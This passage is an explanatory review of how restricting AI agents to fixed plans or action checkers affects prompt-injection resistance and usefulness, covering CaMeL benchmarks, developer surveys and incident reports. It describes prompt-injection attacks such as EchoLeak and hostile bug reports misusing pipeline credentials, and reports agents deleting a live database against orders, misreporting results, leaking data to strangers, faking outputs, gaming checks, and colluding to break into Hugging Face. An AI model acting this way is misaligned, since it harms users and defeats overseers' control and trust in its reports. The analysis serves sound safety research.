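Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, cite a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with prompt injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several specialists under a coordinator. Dividing the tools barely affected average task completion for agents without CaMeL. Its results cover 949 attack cases and 97 harmless tasks per model.

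| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL | Harmless tasks done, no CaMeL | Harmless tasks done, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

This experiment is one of the closest available comparisons between a free agent and a fixed plan, because the model, tasks and tools stay the same. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the data policies, so the results don't include any benefit from checking labels. But CaMeL also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, and the experiment can't separate the effect of doing that from the effect of committing to a plan.

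The protection made a large difference to GPT-4.1 but cut its completed tasks from 76 to 37. GPT-5.5 completed 13 fewer tasks and gained no measurable protection, because none of the attacks had worked on it in the first place. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for GPT-5.5, and that in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested. A fixed plan has the advantage that its protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

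The few attacks that still worked on CaMeL exploited the boundary between agents. A coordinator treated a web page as untrusted data, but then pasted the page's text into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so the attacker's text shaped its plan, even though each agent kept to the plan it had made. Passing instructions and data through separate channels stopped these attacks but lowered task completion by another 7 points for GPT-5.5 and 13 for GPT-4.1.

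Other tests found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a rerun in which CaMeL stopped all 629 of AgentDojo's attacks but completed only 29 of its 97 harmless tasks. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap between results. A planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable performance.

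*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that can't be planned fully in advance. For example, an agent may discover at the checkout that it has to log in first. An unprotected GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of the attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, both figures were zero for GPT-4o and for the three other models in the main comparison, because CaMeL kept the agent from acting on any instruction from a web page, whether helpful or hostile.

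A design called DRIFT starts from a plan but lets software approve some departures from it. With GPT-4o, it completed 30.0% of the tasks, and 0.8% of the attacks succeeded. For that model, relaxing the fixed plan recovered over half of the lost usefulness, with very little loss of protection against these particular attacks.

### Rules written in code

In CaMeL, a model writes the programs. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, tested a system closer to a scripted workflow, where an expert writes the procedure as code and the model handles only limited jobs, such as choosing a restaurant. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, they report that 35.56% of the system's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a team of agents using the same model. Violations of "commonsense" rules fell from 275 to 11, but these rules include returning to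 the starting city and not visiting the same restaurant twice, so breaking one isn't a safety failure.

The size of the improvement is doubtful because the figures conflict. Only 54.44% of the system's plans met all the commonsense rules, which is impossible if 1,000 plans contained only eleven violations. The system's plan-level pass rates are also possible with 180 tasks but not with 1,000, even if averaged over three runs. TravelPlanner has a separate validation set of 180 tasks, so the two systems may have been tested on different tasks.

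Qiu and colleagues also tested whether their system did better only because its code contained the benchmark's rules. They put the same rules into the prompts of three competing systems and compared the systems on 100 tasks. Their system scored 37.2 and the best competitor scored 24.5, which suggests that enforcing a rule in code works better than stating it in a prompt. The code helped less with explicit limits set by users, such as a budget. The system had 336 violations of these limits, compared with 265 for ATLAS, and Qiu and colleagues say it needs additional checks for them.

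Their example from real operations is more relevant to safety. A workflow that diagnoses memory problems on servers sometimes has to copy a program's memory, which briefly freezes the server. About six times a quarter, the workflow did this on a server that was still handling customers. The number fell to zero after the developers added code that refuses the copy until the server is out of service. The code checks a single action, so a developer could also put it in front of an open-ended agent's tool.

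Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested whether fixing the order of steps, allowing one tool per step and checking each output makes repeated runs identical. Two small open-weight models each performed two four-step tasks, calculating expected loan losses and sorting contract clauses. The restrictions made exact repetition significantly more common in one of the four combinations of model and task, and significantly less common in two.

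Most of the remaining variation came from how the models worded their plans. When Dhage kept all the other restrictions and also required a plan in a fixed format, 98% to 100% of runs matched. The study therefore doesn't show that structured planning is enough by itself. The software also logged a standard version of each valid plan instead of the model's own words, which removed differences in wording from the log. Repeatable runs are easier to test, but they aren't necessarily safe, because a system can make the same unsafe payment every time.

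Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring safety in *SafeRun*. They asked five models for running schedules that obeyed rules meant to prevent injury, such as no more than two intense sessions a week and never on consecutive days. The models either had the rules in their prompt, wrote their own planning code, or passed the runner's wishes to a solver, a program that searches for a schedule within the rules. Each figure is the share of 400 schedules that obeyed all the rules.

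| Model | Rules in the prompt | Model writes code | Fixed solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 96.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the last column follow from the design, since the solver enforces the same rules that the test checks. They don't show that the rules protect runners. GPT-5 produced about one unsafe schedule in 400 without a solver, so the solver had almost nothing to prevent. Whether that rate matters depends on the harm. It might be acceptable for bad training weeks but could be expensive for stolen refunds.

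Chen and colleagues left out requests that conflict with the rules, such as a demand for three intense sessions a week, although these are the cases where a model might give in to a user. SafeRun lets the model revise its request to the solver up to five times. Its guarantee comes from restricting the final schedule and doesn't require a fixed sequence of steps.

### Leaving the model free and checking each action

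Another way to restrict an agent is to let it choose its own steps while separate software checks every action, like the blocking software in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. With policy-as-code, developers write the rules for these checks in a language that a program can apply exactly. Hostile text can still lead the model to attempt a forbidden action, but the checker will block it.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used a model to translate written policies into Cedar, a language for access rules, and then applied the rules to recorded runs of agents that worked with medical records. In one set of runs, from a system that already had some built-in safeguards, the rules blocked all 32 adversarial runs that tried to write to a record, but also 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to do so.

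Mondl and colleagues present these figures as a measure of how much of the policy the rules enforce. The figures could also mean that the rules stop nearly all useful work. But one rule required confirmation before any change to a record. An agent in live use could ask for confirmation after a refusal, which isn't possible in a recorded run, so the loss of useful work in practice might be much smaller.

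*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that formally checks each action before an agent takes it. The system converts the proposed action into logical statements, and a solver determines whether the resulting state would break any safety rule. In tests, no attack succeeded and no legitimate action was blocked, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The tests covered only two scenarios, a financial transfer and an attempt to steal company data. The safety guarantee also assumes that the agent can't bypass the check or alter the checker, and it covers only harms that the rules describe.

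### Harmless steps that add up to harm

At the refund desk, changing a customer's bank details and paying a refund to the account on file can each be legitimate requests. An attacker who gets the agent to do both can steal the money, even though each action would pass if checked separately.

A script that never changes bank details before a refund blocks any attack that relies on that sequence, even if nobody anticipated it. This is the main advantage of fixed control flow over checking individual actions, since an agent with a rule checker can carry out any sequence of permitted actions that no rule forbids.

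Restricting control flow helps less when the approved steps can themselves cause harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan allows only finding and moving files, but hostile text could still make it move confidential files to a public drive. A fixed chain can also carry out a harmful request from its own user, as in Hagag and colleagues' code tasks.

A checker that reviews one action at a time can take sequences into account if it has a record of earlier steps. Cedar itself keeps no such record, and Mondl and colleagues list rules about the order of actions as future work. Some of their existing rules still depend on earlier steps, such as one that requires an allergy check before a medication order, so the surrounding software has to supply that information.

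In Wu and colleagues' approach, the rules apply to the state an action would produce, which can include running totals. Suppose refunds are limited to $100 and an attacker requests six refunds of $90 for the same order. A checker that checks only the latest refund would allow all six, for a total of $540. A rule that applies the limit to each order's total would stop the second refund.

CaMeL's labels cover another kind of sequence, in which an agent reads private data in one step and sends it out in a later one. But CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes adding temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, to check a whole program before it starts. With this, the shop could reject any plan that pays a refund after changing bank details, but someone would still have to realize that the combination is dangerous and write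 the rule.

### Is restriction worth its cost?

The AgentDyn results show that a fixed plan can make an agent useless on tasks where it has to respond to what it finds. But many jobs don't need that flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to be able to plan most of its work in advance, and Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring a change of plan. At least seven of the 13 tasks that GPT-5.5 lost under CaMeL must therefore have been lost for another reason. If that reason is poor planning, better models should reduce the loss. The evidence for this is encouraging but uneven. On a benchmark about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 points and Fable 5's by about 21.

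A shop can script its common refunds and pass unusual cases to an employee. Scripting is much less suitable for exploratory work, where most cases are unusual, so checking individual actions is probably the better choice there.

Restriction can also fail when the harmful instruction comes from the user. Tallam and Miller criticize CaMeL's assumption that the user's request is benign. If it isn't, the privileged model will turn it into a harmful plan, which the interpreter will execute. The same can happen when an innocent user pastes in text that contains an attack.

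The refund desk can avoid much of this problem by treating customers' letters as data. The programmer writes the steps before any letter arrives, so a letter can't change them. This doesn't work when the user is supposed to give the instructions, as when an employee asks for a piece of software. The system then needs a model that refuses harmful requests, and at least one model call should include the complete request.

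Scripts also contain mistakes, and a script will repeat a mistake in every case, whereas an agent might notice it. In the tests on industrial equipment, some sub-agents couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the fixed plan continued unchanged. In another of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a user wanted feedback on two websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program to fetch both sites, but it had already written the feedback into the program, including praise for the "clean design" of a site it had never seen. The attack failed, and the paper presents the run as a success.

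Defenders of scripts can reply that an engineer can fix a repeated mistake for every later case. An engineer can also specify when the script should stop. Qiu and colleagues describe a workflow for app crashes that hands a case to a person if it can't match the crash to the source code. This check and another that requires evidence of a likely cause lowered the share of false reports from about 30% to 8%. The reply works less well for CaMeL because the model writes a new program for each task, so correcting one program doesn't correct the next.

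Even a good restriction may not last. If a script sends too many cases to employees, managers will want to give it more tools or let the model handle the exceptions. Mondl and colleagues report from their field tests that overly strict rules lead developers to turn protection off entirely. Approval requests can have a similar effect, since people who receive too many start to approve them without reading.

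Tallam and Miller suggest matching the restriction to the risk, so that reading a calendar needs only a basic check, moving a file may need a quick confirmation, and a bank transfer needs full approval. This would reduce the pressure to weaken the important checks. A company could also require new safety tests whenever someone adds a tool or permission. Both ideas are sensible, but none of these trials followed a system for long enough to show whether its restrictions stayed in place.

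The last objection is that a restricted system can give a company false confidence in the model inside it. A company that tested GPT-4.1 only with CaMeL would have found that attacks succeeded in 0.5% of cases, but without CaMeL they succeeded in 36.1%. Testing only with CaMeL would also have hidden most of the differences between models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were half a percentage point apart with CaMeL and 36 percentage points apart without it.

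The reply is that the 0.5% correctly described the system the company was using. That holds only while the restrictions stay in place, so a company that may relax them later also needs to test the model without them. Software that checks each action can provide some evidence of how the model would behave without restrictions, because it can record blocked attempts during normal use. CaMeL provides much less, because its planning model never reads the hostile text and so cannot follow it.

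## Surveys and incident reports from deployed systems

Developers at many companies also restrict their agents, mostly to make them reliable rather than to stop attackers. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied these restrictions by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 agent developers between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot.

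In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one of the other four systems explored freely, and it did so in a sandbox, with strict automated checks on its work. All survey questions were optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a structured workflow | 80% | 20 interviews |
| Takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
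| Takes fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| Mainly serves the company's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |
| Has people check outputs as part of evaluation | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviews |

The paper presents the 68% as evidence of static workflows, but a limit on the number of steps doesn't fix their order. With eight tools and 10 steps, the open-ended refund desk could still choose among 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, full-length sequences. The 68% measures how soon a person gets involved, and the interviews are better evidence of how freely the agents can plan.

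Even the structured workflows left the model some choices. One system that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks, but the model decides how to carry out each stage. Because each stage is run by a small agent, a safety test of this system would reveal more about the model than a test of the draft-only refund desk.

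### Why builders restrict their agents

The teams wanted systems they could control and experts could check, and many had turned an existing business process into code. They limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the models' plans were unpredictable and long runs were slow. They put correct output ahead of security, which they expected to handle through the system's design, for example by giving an agent read-only access or the same permissions as the employee using it.

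The systems with a fixed order of steps therefore usually had narrow permissions too. If these systems have caused little harm, the study can't show which of the two restrictions is the reason.

Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions of the system. If one of these teams later loosens its scripted workflow into an agent, it will have no earlier score to compare with the agent's. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one would break their workflow, so a test result may not hold after a change of model even when the script stays the same.

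The sample probably favors cautious, successful projects. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network and found others through referrals, mostly in the Americas. They also advertised the survey on social media and at events linked to the University of California, Berkeley. They looked for working systems, so projects that failed and closed are largely missing. The builders described their own systems, without an outside audit. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as estimates of how common each practice is.

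The figures may also be out of date, because developers have since released models that can do more without help. But people don't always use an agent's full freedom. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that could schedule their own work and resume it every half hour. The agents rarely did so, even when instructed to act autonomously, and people started most of their actions. Bugs in the scheduling software may explain part of this, although the pattern continued after an upgrade fixed some of them. Six agents in a laboratory can't show a trend, and only a repeat of the 2025 survey would show whether companies have loosened their step limits.

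### Moving a task from the model to a script

*Building an internal agent*, an account by the engineer Larson, comes unusually close to providing the missing comparison between a script and an agent with the same tools. It describes a chat channel at the company Imprint where programmers post code changes that need review. People often forgot to mark a change as finished after someone merged it into the main code. Larson gave a model four written steps: read the last ten messages, find the link in each, check the status of the change, and add an emoji to those that were merged or closed.

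This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked changes that nobody had merged, and colleagues then ignored those changes. An agent at the refund desk that closed unanswered complaints would cause similar harm by hiding them from the people who could correct the mistake.

Larson's team then added a setting that lets a Python script control a task instead of the model. The script has the same tools, data and permissions the model had, and can still call a model for a particular step. Larson reports that this has worked very well for complex workflows, but gives no error rates.

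The emoji task also shows why such a comparison is hard to interpret. Checking whether a change has been merged is a simple lookup that needs no language model. If the script stopped the false marks, it may have done so by removing the model's judgment altogether. A script that used a model to interpret each status might still have made some of the errors.

At Imprint, every task starts with the model in control. Engineers write a script only when the model proves too slow or unreliable, so they learn from the agent's failures which steps need one. A company that starts with scripts and later moves to agents doesn't learn this in advance.

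### How developers supervise agents

Limiting an agent to 10 steps before a person intervenes helps only if the person notices problems. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about their work with coding agents. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, sometimes watched the agent work, and reviewed the result.

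Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning during a run unless something seemed wrong, such as an unusually long running time. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers had already divided large jobs into small tasks that were quick to finish and easy to check. By dividing the work, the developers supplied much of the control flow themselves, so the same product could have a lot of freedom to plan with one user and very little with another.

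Developers also varied how thoroughly they reviewed the agent's work depending on the job. One read and approved every line of code for larger systems, while another let the agent "run wild" when building a demo. Some took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had done what its plan said, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second shortcut would fail with an agent like the one in the clinical trial experiment, which changed the data to pass the check.

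Intervening during a run was also difficult. One developer found that when an agent went off track, giving it better information didn't correct it, and the only solution was to stop it and start again. These developers were heavy users, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Less experienced users may well supervise their agents less effectively.

### Security flaws in fixed workflows

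In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An email from an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Copilot followed a short, fixed sequence in which it retrieved material and the model wrote an answer, so the flaw didn't depend on the model making a plan. Testers of this workflow could have found the flaw by putting hostile emails in the mailbox and checking whether any data left the company. A chat test of the same model would probably have missed it, because the leak also depended on how the surrounding software handled the answer.

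Automated software-build pipelines have had a similar problem. They run a fixed series of jobs whenever someone reports a bug or proposes a change, and in some pipelines a model now reads the report. In December 2025 another security company, Aikido Security, showed that hostile text in a report could make the model misuse the pipeline's credentials. Aikido found exposed pipelines at several large companies, and Google fixed one in its Gemini CLI project.

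In some of these pipelines, the model could run commands during its step, so the script contained a small agent. The code controlled when the model ran but not what it did with the credentials. A tester could have discovered this by using a hostile bug report and fake credentials, but not by using only reports from trusted colleagues.

Security researchers looking for flaws made both discoveries, and neither is evidence of how often attackers succeeded. They do show that a fixed order of steps doesn't protect a workflow when one step both processes hostile text and has access to something valuable.

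### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit when the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had ordered it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention the case among irreversible errors, but Lemkin recovered the data.

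Testing a workflow that could only edit code would not have revealed this failure. As in the earlier rollback example, a tester could have scripted the steps up to the deletion and then let the model choose between deleting the database and asking Lemkin. But someone would have had to think of the deletion in advance.

Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. This separation changes the agent's permissions but not its control flow. The company also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan work without changing anything.

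### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues studied similar failures in a two-week test in which 20 AI researchers tried to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the assistant that Wei and colleagues had used for their simulated workplaces. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, a lasting memory and unrestricted access to the command line of its own virtual computer. The paper describes 11 cases of failure.

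In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later pressed it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it searched for alternatives and suggested resetting the whole account. After the researcher agreed twice, the agent wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the email software and could still see the message in the online mailbox.

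A script without a deletion step would have stopped at the first request. The agent needed some freedom to plan so it could look for another way, and enough access to carry out the reset. But a scripted test could have directly presented the model with the choice of whether to take such a drastic step for a stranger. The tester would also have had to check the mailbox, because the agent's report was wrong.

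Other cases involved even less planning. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the email's full text. Another gave a stranger the senders and subjects of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine, after he claimed to be in a hurry. A scripted mailbox assistant could make either mistake in a single step. To catch both, a test would have to include indirect requests and requests from people with no right to the data. Code that checked who was asking would prevent much of the harm in both scripted assistants and open-ended agents.

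### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident so far happened during a safety evaluation. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the agents found a way to communicate with each other, and hundreds broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets.

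According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The independent evaluator METR sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

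The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they assumed the scoring software would reject answers obtained improperly, so they attacked Hugging Face to find out how the software worked. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

Tasks with no solution were an important cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore

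(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Part of this may reflect longer runs, since agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion.

Training had also contributed. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website had no option for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer, changed the time and received a reward. In a workflow restricted to the website, the model would simply have failed, and the result would not have shown what it would do to avoid failing.

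### Which parts a workflow test could have found

The agents found the message board by probing a shared software service over many hours, which required network access, time and the freedom to plan. A model following a fixed sequence of ordinary steps would not have found it. Wijk and colleagues also think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it worked.

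Joining the attack required less freedom. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, although they recognized that it was outside their task. A scripted test that showed a model the same messages and asked for its next action might have revealed a willingness to join, but only if the tester had already thought of such a message board.

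After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt. This effect is far larger than the one Gringras measured with multiple-choice questions, and it means that a reassuring test of ChatGPT could have badly underestimated the danger in the research environment.

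The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning freedom, because it combines the effects of the scaffold and the prompt. ChatGPT's instructions might have discouraged the model from attacking anything, even if it could still choose every step. The comparison also comes from the company responsible for the incident.

People had a chance to stop the agents earlier. On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents misusing the same service in an ExploitGym evaluation but decided to let the evaluation continue. The agents later overloaded the service, and OpenAI took it offline on July 5, but evaluations resumed two days later.

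### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond the tasks they had assigned. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help.

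Both articles rely on the same report in *The Wall Street Journal*, so they don't confirm each other. They give no failure rates and don't describe how the tested systems worked. Still, a test of a workflow that offered only authorized actions could not have shown that the model exceeds its assignments.

### What incident reports can't show

Most of the famous incidents involve open-ended agents, but this doesn't prove that agents fail more often than workflows. The number of incidents that the public hears about is

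reported incidents = number of runs × failure rate × chance that a failure becomes public.

Press reports can't show whether agents or workflows fail more often, because nobody publishes how many runs each completes or what share of their failures becomes public. Suppose the press reports 20 incidents with agents and five with workflows in one year. If agents completed 8 million runs and workflows 1 million, agents had four times as many reported incidents but half the reported rate, at 2.5 per million runs compared with 5. If half of all agent failures but only a tenth of workflow failures became public, the true rates would be 5 and 50 per million. Other assumptions would make agents look much worse than workflows.

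Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to show that certain failures are possible, for which one example is enough, rather than estimate failure rates. They also describe five attempts that the agents resisted, for example by refusing to help fake an email. The published cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they aren't a random sample of the two weeks of conversations.

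The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception, because Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, though OpenAI withheld the exact number. If it launched 20,000, about 6% used the message board and 3.5%, or 700 agents, joined the attack. Those 700 are statistically closer to one event than to 700 independent failures, because the agents read the same messages and followed each other's instructions.

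Whether a failure becomes public depends partly on who it harms. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced its own role. When an agent damages only its owner's files, there is no outside victim to report it. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, and Dhanorkar and colleagues had trouble recruiting developers from other firms because of confidentiality agreements. However, an agent failing in a strange way is more likely to attract attention than a script sending a few hundred customers the wrong refund.

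Differences in permissions make the comparison even harder. The agents in these incidents could delete a live database, run any command on their computers or work without the usual safeguards. Many of the workflows in Pan and colleagues' interviews could only read data or suggest actions for a person to approve. No agent could have deleted data with read-only access, and a workflow might also have deleted something important if it had the same access as Replit's agent.

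Even a careful investigation can leave the cause uncertain. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigators could examine and had the right to remove confidential details, although the investigators say their report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, even though it was one of the two models involved in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked, though all the faked calls the investigators found were small experiments.

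METR had called for deeper access than this in late July, just before its investigation began. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. With that access, investigators could also replay an incident with the same model, tools and permissions but a fixed order of steps. This would show whether the incident depended on the agent's freedom to plan.
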